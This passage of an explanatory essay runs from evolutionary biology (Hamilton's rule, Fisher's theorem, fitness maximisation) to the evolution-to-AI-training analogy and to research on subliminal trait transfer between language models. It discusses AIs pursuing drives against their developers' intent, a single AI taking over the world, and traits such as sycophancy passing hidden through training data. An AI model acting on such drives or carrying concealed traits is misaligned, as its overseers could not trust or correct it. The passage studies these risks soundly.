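Here r₁ and b₁ are the ordinary relatedness and benefit, b₂ is the bonus, and r₂ = r + (1 − r)p̄ is the probability that a helper's partner also helps. This condition gave the 25% threshold above. The cost stays at 1, the benefit at 1.5 and the bonus at 0.4, however many individuals help. David Queller proposed a rule of this form in 1985 and developed the general version of rb > c in 1992. Van Veelen extends the 1985 rule to any number of terms, which covers cases such as when a little help is useful but a lot is harmful.

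Van Veelen proposes choosing among these rules as statisticians choose among models, by testing which terms the data support. If b and c change with the composition of the population, the rule probably lacks a term. This seems better than choosing the most general rule, because it selects the rule whose numbers are most likely to remain valid when the population changes.

Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes this framework because it describes cooperation more realistically, but notes that it still does not predict the outcome of selection, which one must specify in advance. A reviewer of van Veelen's paper doubted that field biologists could estimate the additional terms, since they rarely estimate even r, b and c. Field biologists more often test whether related animals help one another more. Birch and Okasha report ample support for that broader prediction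 in microbes, insects and vertebrates.

### Robots and squirrels

Numerical tests of Hamilton's rule are informative only if the rule could fail. Van Veelen showed in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) that it can fail if the costs and benefits come from comparing what happens with and without the behaviour, but not if they come from regression. In his reply to the reviewers of the 2025 paper, he argues that all 12 studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests rest on the mistaken idea that the regression version could fail.

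Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller avoided this problem in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) by setting the costs and benefits themselves. They simulated small robots that searched for food in groups of eight and pushed it to a wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward, c, or give it up so that the other seven shared a larger reward, b. Artificial genes determined the connections in the neural network that controlled each robot. Over 500 generations, robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes, with occasional random changes.

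The researchers combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit, from 0.01 to 0.99. Since rb > c is the same as r > c/b, sharing should spread when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. Sharing became common above that threshold and stayed rare below it. This was a real test of the special version because, contrary to Hamilton's original assumptions, genes interacted in their effects on behaviour and some mutations had large effects. But the rewards were additive by design, so the experiment does not show how well the rule works with synergy.

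Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues tested the rule in the wild in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (2010). Red squirrels in Canada's Yukon live alone on separate territories, and a mother occasionally takes in a pup whose own mother has died. The researchers found only five adoptions in about two decades of records. They estimated the benefit as how much adoption improved the orphan's chance of survival, and the cost as how much adding one pup reduced the survival of the adopter's own litter. This cost rises with litter size, so a mother with many pups should adopt only a closer relative.

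All five orphans were relatives of the females that adopted them. Females adopted when rb was greater than c, and did not adopt nearby related orphans when rb was less than c. Here too the results could have contradicted the rule, because the researchers estimated costs and benefits from survival and not from the spread of a gene. But five adoptions are few, and the costs are averages over many litters rather than each adopter's actual loss. The study also tested whether mothers behave as one would expect from Hamilton's rule, without tracking a gene for adoption over generations.

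## Whether fitness is maximised or aimed at

The robots that shared food and the squirrels that adopted orphans behaved as though they were calculating their inclusive fitness, although neither could do so. Ecologists often describe organisms this way, and many think natural selection maximises fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch quotes textbooks that take this for granted and reports that most population geneticists doubt it. Some writers on AI base a warning on a further claim, that selection shaped humans for fitness but humans do not want it. These claims are separate because selection could raise average fitness without making any organism act as if it maximised its own, and an organism could act that way without aiming at fitness.

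### Fisher's fundamental theorem

According to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930), a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its current genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection never lowers average fitness. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

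The simplest version follows from the Price equation. It assumes that organisms reproduce alone and that offspring have the same fitness as their parent. W is absolute fitness, W̄ is its mean, and relative fitness w is W/W̄. The trait in the equation is fitness itself.

1. The selection term is Cov(w, W). Since w is W divided by W̄, this equals Cov(W, W)/W̄, which is Var(W)/W̄.
2. The transmission term is zero, because offspring have their parent's fitness.

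The result is:

change in mean fitness = Var(W) / W̄

In the earlier population of 100 A's with a fitness of 1.2 and 100 B's with a fitness of 1.0, each type differs from the mean by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. The mean therefore rises by 0.01/1.1 = 0.009, from 1.1 to 1.109. Once only A's remain, there is no variance and the mean stays at 1.2.

Sexual reproduction complicates this, because parents with a good combination of genes do not pass on the whole combination. Fisher therefore used only the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness explained by a straight-line relationship between fitness and the number of copies of a gene variant. In an example from Grafen's *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018), individuals with two, one and no copies of a variant have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population.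 The variant's frequency rises from 40% to 44% in one generation, and the theorem gives an increase in mean fitness of 0.011. The actual increase is 0.007 if the organisms mate at random and 0.022 if they fertilise themselves. Selection is the same in both cases, but the two mating systems distribute the copies differently among the offspring.

The theorem also leaves out changes in the conditions of life. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, discuss why the average clutch size in many bird populations does not grow, even though clutch size is heritable and larger clutches seem to bring higher fitness. Competition for land could explain this. Suppose half the birds are three times as aggressive as the others and hold territories three times as large. The aggressive birds raise six young each and the others two, for an average of four. If the young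 take after their parents and the number of adults stays constant, three quarters of the next generation are aggressive.

At the old clutch sizes, the average would now be five, which is the increase of one that the formula gives (a variance of 4 divided by a mean of 4). But there is no more land than before, and more of each bird's neighbours are aggressive. Birds of both types hold a fifth less land than their parents did, so clutches fall to 4.8 and 1.6, and the average is four again.

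Fisher called this loss the "deterioration of the environment", and he counted even changes in the frequencies of other genes as part of the environment. For decades most biologists thought his theorem described the total change in mean fitness. In 1972 Price worked out that Fisher had meant only the gain from selection. Frank and Slatkin point out that the theorem therefore makes no general prediction about how a population will evolve.

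### How selection can lower average fitness

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that these payoffs are numbers of offspring, that offspring inherit their single parent's strategy, and that partners meet at random in a large population, so that relatedness is zero. If x is the share of cooperators, then:

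- cooperators average 3x offspring
- defectors average 5x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 + 4x
- the population averages 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors have 1 + x more offspring than cooperators, so they do better at every value of x. The population's average falls whenever x falls.

| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
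| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Nearly 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

If 90% of the population are cooperators at the start, fewer than 1% are after eight generations. With all the payoffs halved, the shares would be the same, but a population of cooperators that grew by 50% each generation would turn into a population of defectors that shrank by 50% each generation.

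Fisher's theorem still holds here. When half the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is 0.5625, and dividing by the mean of 2.25 gives a gain in mean fitness of 0.25. Cooperators fall to one third of the next generation, and if each type kept its old fitness, the mean would rise to 2.5. But everyone now meets more defectors, so cooperators average 1 offspring and defectors 2.33, and the mean falls from 2.25 to 1.89.

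Grafen defends Fisher's way of dividing the change. He argues that selection has no foresight, so a measure of selection should include only current fitness differences, not their later consequences. Birch objects that in cases like this one, selection itself causes the loss by making defectors common. Someone could restrict the claim to selection in a constant environment, but selection among these players always changes the environment, so the restricted claim would never apply to them.

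Grafen accepts that selection can reduce average fitness in such games. He claims that selection improves organisms at each moment, as measured by a standard that keeps changing. This description is defensible, but it gives no reason to expect a population to become more productive, or even to survive.

### Organisms that act as if they maximised fitness

A population of defectors has the lowest average fitness in the table, yet each member is doing as well as it can given what the others do. It has one offspring and would have none if it cooperated. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Ecologists who say that organisms maximise fitness often mean something like this, which is consistent with a fall in average fitness.

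Grafen has tried to prove a connection between selection and this kind of maximising in a project called Formal Darwinism. He borrowed the decision problem from economics, which consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximise. The options are the traits an organism could feasibly have. In his 2002 version, the quantity is the organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population's average. His 2006 version allows for social behaviour, and the quantity is inclusive fitness.

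Grafen links this problem to the Price equation through two properties of a population. There is "scope for selection" if some heritable score, real or hypothetical, would change its average in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible trait once it appeared. He proved that:

- if every individual has the best feasible trait, there is neither scope nor potential
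- if all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope
- if some individuals do better than others, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with the quantity maximised
- if there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible trait

The proofs assume that no mutations occur, that parents pass on their genes without bias, and that all individuals face the same problem. They also assume that a trait's success does not depend on how common it is, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma above. Other researchers have suggested treating the population's current makeup as part of the environment, but then the best option can change every generation.

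Birch accepts the proofs but denies they show that selection leads to maximising fitness. An ecologist wants to know what organisms will be like once evolution settles, and a population can settle while there is still scope and potential for selection. For example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant resist malaria, people with two copies have sickle-cell disease, and people with none lack the protection. Suppose that fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two. Under random mating, the population settles at a stable mix where 79% have no copies, 20% have one and 1% have two, so only a fifth of people have the trait with the highest fitness.

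The reverse can also happen. If everybody had exactly one copy, there would be no differences in fitness and no better feasible trait, so Grafen's conditions for optimality would hold. But after one generation of random mating, only half the children would have one copy. Grafen himself points out such cases and concedes that they may call the meaning of his links into question.

Selection may also never reach a stable outcome. Some strains of *Escherichia coli* make a toxin and an antidote, and they kill strains that have neither. A strain with only the antidote outgrows the toxin makers because making the toxin slows growth. A strain with neither outgrows the antidote-only strain, and then the toxin makers can invade again. The bacteria get no closer to a best design, even though each strain beats the one before it. Grafen's links hold throughout such a cycle, so we can't use them to work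 out how common cycles are.

Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" partly supports the idea that selection maximises fitness. A population may stop temporarily at points like the sickle-cell mix until a mutation, such as one that gives malaria resistance to all its carriers, removes the genetic obstacle. But this takes time, and the environment has to stay the same until it happens. Birch recommends dropping the search for a universal principle. Some traits come close to maximising fitness, and biologists can ask what conditions made this possible in each case.

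### From human evolution to AI training

An organism can act as if it maximised fitness without knowing what fitness is. Humans can understand fitness, and Yudkowsky asks in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) why they still do not pursue it. His main example is contraception. People enjoy sex whether or not it can lead to children, and have no instinctive revulsion at condoms.

Yudkowsky thinks a creature that wanted only inclusive fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it had worked out that it needed food to reproduce, and would give up sweets if they reduced its fitness. But our distant ancestors could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help them survive the winter and breed in spring. Selection instead produced brains that found fat and sugar rewarding, because a reward that comes within seconds can teach an animal what to eat.

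When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already liked. Replacing all those rewards with one desire for fitness would have required many coordinated changes, but evolution proceeds in small steps. It would also have required knowledge that biologists acquired only in the last century. Selection for fitness instead produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for food, sex, status and music, which people pursue whether or not doing so leads to more children.

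Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, defended the claim about humans in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), posted under the name So8res. In another essay that year he used it as an analogy for AI. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting a large set of internal numbers so that the system scores better on some measure. The argument compares this process with evolution:

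1. Evolution selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, the usual name for inclusive fitness in this debate.
2. The resulting humans do not want fitness. They want things that used to go along with it.
3. Once humans were intelligent enough to invent things like contraception, they could get what they wanted without the fitness.
4. A trained AI may likewise want things that went along with a high score in training, and pursue them at the expense of what its developers intended once it is capable enough.

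*A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), answers the objection that many people do want children. Sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, whereas people who wanted to spread their genes would compete to donate. Few tyrants tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

The two also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, which prevents all illness and leaves the child's personality intact. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes. An AI that valued friendliness only as humans value genetic fitness might then invent something that does to friendliness what birth control does to reproduction. The thought experiment clearly separates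 caring about children from caring about genes, but the book only predicts how parents would respond.

In the comments on Soares's essay, Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that some people do base their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. She argued that humans are mediocre fitness maximisers in an environment that has changed too fast, and that contraception now favours people who want children for their own sake. Suppose 10% of people have this desire, have twice as many children as everyone else, and pass the desire on to all of them. They would be 18% of the next generation, 31% of the one after, and 64% after four generations. Imperfect inheritance would slow this growth or stop it early. Another commenter answered that a future majority of such people does not make present-day humans maximisers. Tekofsky later attributed part of the disagreement to different definitions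 of an optimiser.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a more serious objection to the analogy, which is that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It adjusted genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person's values then formed during their lifetime. Pope compared this to steering a plane to an airport only by choosing the shape of its body before take-off. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that does the thinking. Ancestral humans also had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not have favoured brains that learned to value it, whereas an AI is likely to acquire a concept of human values during training.

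James Payor replied that training, like evolution, cannot find and edit a separate component for values. Both keep whatever small changes improve results, and training may build up a tangle of tendencies. He also doubted that ancestral humans lacked any concept related to fitness, since people have long cared about their families' power and the number of their descendants.

Pope seems right that how far people have departed from fitness is poor evidence of how far an AI will depart from its training, because the two processes differ in the respects he lists. Yudkowsky's own explanation supports this, since he says a human engineer would have built in the goal explicitly. But Payor shows that direct adjustment does not guarantee the intended values, because training rewards good results, and different motives can produce the same results in training.

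### Whether evolution had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI and psychology, disputes the argument's first step. He holds that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment, and is not itself what selection favours. Selection favours dark-winged moths on sooty trees and pale-winged moths on clean ones. Among the bacteria above, it favours making a toxin at one time and not at another. If evolution never consistently selected humans for a single thing, they cannot have turned away from it.

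A philosophical paper on the *concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a similar conclusion. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under all of them. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. The trait-centred definitions of selection that Jeler describes also fit this view.

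Sotala contrasts evolution with the training of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its training always rewarded winning, even though the best tactics depended on the opponent. He compares the bacteria to a Go program whose trainers rewarded it for winning until it won consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again. A critic replied that evolution and AlphaGo's training are alike, because winning positions vary with the opponent's tactics just as ways of reproducing vary with the dangers in the environment.

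The Price equation allows selection to be described as having no constant target, if we look at traits, or as always applying the same criterion, if we look at fitness. In its selection term, Cov(w, z), w is always relative fitness, but the trait z can be wing colour in one study and toxin production in another, and its covariance with fitness can change sign. AI training has a similar structure, because a score determines which behaviours become more common, and different behaviours earn a high score at different stages. Sotala's correction therefore separates evolution from training less sharply than he suggests.

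The same critic accepted that calling fitness evolution's objective is sloppy, but argued that the analogy requires only that selection favoured certain drives for their effects in one environment, and that the drives persisted when those effects changed. The critic stressed abstract drives, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which people act on by reasoning about what to do. These drives led people to eradicate smallpox only after they understood germs and vaccines. An AI with similarly abstract drives could begin to act in ways that nobody saw in training.

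Sotala agreed that old drives can produce new behaviour, but questioned whether this amounts to a drastic change of values. Ancient people would have understood the wish to end a disease, and modern readers understand the motives of Homer's characters. He thought people would generally be happy if an AI's values carried over to new situations in this way. He accepted that an AI's behaviour may depart from its training by some unknown amount, but rejected the claim that the human record shows catastrophic departure is the default.

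The smallpox example shows that a drive's consequences can be hard to foresee, but not that what people wanted conflicted with what their drives had previously led them to want. Contraception is better evidence of conflict because it prevents the outcome that once made the desire for sex advantageous.

### Whether humans are a success for evolution

Another reply is that evolution succeeded with humans. The population has grown from at most a few million before farming to more than eight billion now, and the number of copies of human genes has grown with it. On this view, people's motives are imperfect but have still greatly increased what evolution selected for, so the human case is evidence that training can work.

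Humans, at eight billion people, have high fitness if fitness means total gene copies, but selection among humans depends on relative frequency. Average relative fitness within a species is always 1, however fast the species grows, so humans as a group do not have high relative fitness. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* goes further and suggests that selection in sexual species in effect optimises for a larger share of the species' descendants and ignores how fast the species as a whole multiplies.

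Comparing species does not settle the matter either. The ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter* far outnumbers humans, with around 10²⁸ cells, and plants have the greatest total weight. Humans might control the most energy, but selection does not act on that quantity as such.

Even if total copies were the right measure, success so far would not guarantee success later. Most of the growth in human numbers came from falling death rates, and many countries now have too few births to replace their populations. One opponent called the reply circular, because a species that destroyed itself with AI would not have been a success. A defender of the reply conceded that it works less well for a single AI that takes over the world. He compared that AI to a medieval person with magical powers, and estimated a 50% to 90% chance that a world remade to suit such a person would still contain very many human genes.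 He expected many AI systems instead, whose differing aims would partly cancel out, leaving their shared care for humans.

### The argument under each definition

If fitness means an individual's number of offspring, the argument's claim about humans is plainly true. Most people in rich countries could have more children than they do, and few men donate sperm as often as they can. The claim is also true of these individuals if fitness is relative, and the size of the human population is then irrelevant. The claim that humans are a success therefore holds only if fitness means the total number of gene copies.

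It is harder to tell whether people maximise the long-run growth of their lineage. Parents with two well-supported children might end up with more great-grandchildren than parents with five poor ones, so contraception alone does not show that people fail to maximise it. Tekofsky argued that investing in fewer children can produce more descendants later. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Soares's essay, doubted this because wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates. He suggested that the best strategy might be to raise many poor children with few options, and that a parent who maximised fitness would not find that idea revolting. Tekofsky conceded that poorer parents tend to have more children, but thought that richer ones might be trying to maximise fitness and misjudging how to do it.

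A person without children might still have high inclusive fitness by helping relatives. But a niece or nephew counts half as much as a child, so to make up for not having one child, the person's help would have to lead to two nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have existed. Few childless people could do this, and hardly anyone tries to.

If fitness is only a measure of selection, as Sotala holds, then evolution has no goal that humans could have failed to adopt, and the argument has to rest on particular drives. A taste for sugar helped people when sugar was scarce, and it persists where sugar is plentiful and damages their health. This shows that a tendency can outlast the benefits that led to its selection, under any definition of fitness. It does not show which tendencies an AI will acquire in training or how much harm they would do.

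## What would count as offspring and kin among AI systems

Biologists who disagree about fitness can usually agree on what an offspring is, but AI systems have no agreed equivalent. "The fittest AI wins" could therefore mean that the most used model will spread, that the model with the most successors will shape later models, that one company will outgrow the rest, or that some behavior will appear in more and more models.

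An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. An operator runs the model by loading the file onto computers, and each loaded version is a running copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that models are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the very high cost of training over millions of copies.

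### Four candidates

| Candidate | Parent | Offspring | What is inherited | Fitness | Who or what decides on reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | The stored file, or an earlier copy | Another running copy | All the weights | New copies started per existing copy | Operators, in response to users' demand |
| Line of successive models | An earlier model | A later model trained from its weights or outputs | Weights, or behaviour learned from outputs | Number of later models trained from it | Developers' staff |
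| Developer | A company or laboratory | A company that former employees found | People, know-how, methods | Number of spin-offs | Founders and investors |
| Behaviour | The behaviour in one model | The same behaviour in another model | The behaviour itself | Further models that acquire it, per model that has it | Whoever chooses the training data, often without noticing the behaviour |

Running copies of a model have the most accurate inheritance, but one copy does not normally produce another, because operators load both from the same file. A copy that happens to serve its user well therefore leaves no more copies than any other copy does. Operators can change how many copies of that model they start next month, so fitness belongs to the model as a type. Selection among copies can then change the shares of existing models, but new variation arises only when somebody trains a new model.

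Lines of models vary widely, but people choose which models to build on, so selection among them resembles cattle breeding more than natural selection. Few models serve as parents, so drift can also have a large effect. For example, one abandoned project can end a line that was otherwise likely to continue.

Developers rarely reproduce, if reproduction means that a developer's former employees found a new one. OpenAI has at least one offspring by this definition, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Doubling a developer's revenue counts as growth rather than reproduction.

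A behaviour can spread even as every model that first showed it goes out of use, just as a business routine can outlive the firm that invented it. Behaviours are therefore a promising candidate, if someone can show that models pass them on.

Godfrey-Smith's warning about routines applies here too, because an argument has to be about the same candidate throughout. Running copies are perfect copies, successive models vary widely, and the fierce competition is largely between developers. Combining these traits therefore does not show that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions.

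### Copies against descendants

In a hypothetical example, model A has 900,000 running copies, and its developer retires it without training a successor from it. Model B has 100,000 running copies, and developers train three later models from it. A ranks higher by number of copies, with 90% of the total, but B ranks higher by number of descendants. If each model counts as one individual, the mean number of offspring is 1.5, so A's relative fitness is 0 and B's is 2.

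Suppose that A flatters its users, B is blunt, and B's successors inherit its bluntness and replace both models. A survey of running copies would find 90% flatterers before the change and none after it. A forecast of later models based on the first survey would have to weight each copy by its reproductive value in the line of models, which is zero for all 900,000 copies of A. The number of copies still matters for other purposes, such as assessing harm. If flattery harms people, A did most of the harm because most of the running copies were copies of A.

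Tracing the behaviour could change the result again. If B's developers had included A's answers in the training data for the three successors, all three might flatter their users, even though nobody had trained A's weights further.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says the model had a people-pleasing style and that some users had grown attached to it. OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred it and needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas to other models.

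OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day, The Decoder reported. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it remained available through the API, the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o by starting new copies from the stored file. This was reproduction if we count running copies, but only survival if we count models, because the weights were the same as before. A dormant seed that germinates is likewise still one seed. GPT-4o's style apparently helped it survive, but survival adds to fitness only if it leads to more offspring.

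GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT also doesn't mean that its lineage has ended. Before retiring it, OpenAI could have trained several later models from its weights or conversations, or none, and the usage figures would be the same either way.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on users who wanted another kind of descendant and tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves. A user who instructs another model to imitate GPT-4o's manner copies its behaviour but not its weights. Training another model on saved GPT-4o conversations could also pass on traits that nobody had thought to describe.

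### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a model and give one copy, the "teacher", a standing instruction that it loves owls.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of random numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
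3. Train a second copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal, although its training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the original team found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

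The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named the cat 3% of the time. When they froze the weights and trained only a low-rank adapter, a very small set of added numbers, it did so 87% of the time. They picked the training speed that gave the strongest transfer for each method, so 87% is nearer to a maximum than to a typical result. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found much smaller effects. Across five open models, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the largest rise was 9.1 points, in Qwen2.5-7B.

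Nief and colleagues regard the effect as a fragile by-product of low-rank adapters. They did not see it in Meta's Llama 3.1 or when they trained all of a student's weights. Feng and colleagues reply that students trained this way do acquire the trait but need vastly more data. Both results suggest that heritability in AI models depends on the training method, as heritability in animals depends on the conditions in which they grow up.

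Developers can also reduce transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty that kept the student's answers close to the original model's early in training, which cut the average rise from 3.0 points to 0.2. In a second experiment, where students learned from a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, the penalty cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics. However, Feng and colleagues found that penalties on changes to the weights made transfer stronger.

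### How far a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction about owls shifts the activity inside the teacher's network in a particular direction. This shift makes owl answers more likely and, because of quirks of that network, slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student that starts from the same network can match those numbers by acquiring the same shift, and the preference for owls comes with it. In a different network, the shift that favours owls affects numbers differently, so learning to match the teacher's numbers does little to produce it. When the researchers blocked the shift while the teacher was generating numbers, students no longer acquired the trait.

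Later work found that a shared base helps greatly but is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The study compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
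|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains in the last column exclude the many runs that did not exceed the controls, so transfer between different models is typically weaker than those gains. The strongest transfer also tended to occur after training so long that the student's general language ability got worse.

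Tang and colleagues got a different result in another experiment, which used a richer teaching signal. The student wrote ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Developers already use this method to train small models from large ones, so it may matter more in practice than training on number sequences.

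### Whether the trait lasts

A trait must survive more than one round of copying for selection to build on it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed an owl preference through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on numbers generated by the previous one. The first teacher, which had been trained on text about owls, mentioned them in every answer to questions about animals. Its students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

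The first step therefore preserved the trait about as poorly as inheritance did in the earlier example, where firms only half resembled their parents. After that, each generation kept about 90% of its parent's rate on average. If the rate had halved every time, it would have fallen to about 0.1% by the tenth generation. However, the experiment followed only three lines, and the researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter.

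A model can also inherit a trait without showing it, so measuring behaviour alone can miss inheritance. Nief and colleagues trained a student under one standing instruction and found that it named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% under a different one. In the lines that Vo and colleagues followed, the tenth generation never mentioned owls once the standing instruction was removed, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model produced owl answers 18.9% of the time, even without the instruction.

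Copying can change a trait as well as weaken it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested preferences for 30 colours, reports that student models sometimes moved further toward a related colour than toward the teacher's preferred one, an effect it calls off-diagonal transfer.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested seven traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism, by repeatedly training models on their predecessors' outputs. The traits mostly faded or held steady, though they sometimes grew. When models learned from documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Traits grew reliably only when each model continued from the previous one's weights and training rewarded it for preferring that model's answers to the original model's. The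 effect mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the original weights.

Selection caused none of these changes. Each model in a line had exactly one successor, so no trait could correlate with having more offspring. The selection term in the Price equation was therefore zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. If later models turn out to be more sycophantic than earlier ones, that alone does not show that sycophantic models outcompeted others.

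The filter in the owl experiment, by contrast, created differences in reproduction. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random starting choices. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Two further teachers, with larger adapters, brought owls into most of their number answers. The filter removed nearly all of that material, and these teachers' students hardly mentioned owls. These two cases suggest how filtering could favour traits that do not show in the data, though they are too few to establish a rule.

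### Inheritance from many parents

In the experiments, each student model has one teacher, but commercial models have mixed ancestry. A new model may start from its predecessor's weights, learn from the answers of a rival company's model, and train on web pages that dozens of other models helped to write. Vo and colleagues observe that real training forms a graph rather than a chain, and that nobody yet knows whether subliminal traits persist when so many sources are combined.

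Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so the resulting model can have two distinguishable parents: the base model that supplied its starting weights and the teacher that influenced its style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares students that started from the same base models but learned from different teachers. The students tended to reproduce their teacher's characteristic sentence patterns.

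Traits can pass between developers when one developer's model is trained on the output of another's. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model, was trained on records of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that it acquired the teacher's full range of actions but used them with less variety. The resemblance had little to do with success, since successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and failed attempts shared 19.3%.

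A model's ancestors also include things other than models, such as published methods. Edward Hu and colleagues first released the paper on low-rank adaptation in 2021, and the technique spread because engineers read about it and applied it to models from Alibaba, Google and Meta.

The number of offspring becomes uncertain when a model has several parents. If a new model draws on four earlier ones and each is credited with a whole offspring, the new model is counted four times. Biologists avoid this in sexual species by giving each parent half the credit, which matches the share of genes it contributed. Nobody has an equivalent measure for training data. A developer could estimate how much each source contributed to one trait by retraining without each source in turn, but the shares might be quite different for another trait.

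Mixing also reduces the differences that selection acts on. Suppose two developers' models score 1 and 0 on some trait, and each new model takes three quarters of its score from its developer's previous model and one quarter from the rival's previous model. The scores become 0.75 and 0.25, then 0.625 and 0.375, so the gap halves with every generation. Selection between the two lines therefore has less effect over time, unless the developers keep introducing new differences.

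### Relatedness between copies

Copies of a model have identical weights, and biologists assign clones a relatedness of one. This might suggest that kin selection will make AI copies cooperate, which would be relevant to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's writing on cooperation among AIs. The calculation below applies the biological definition to AI copies and is not a published result.

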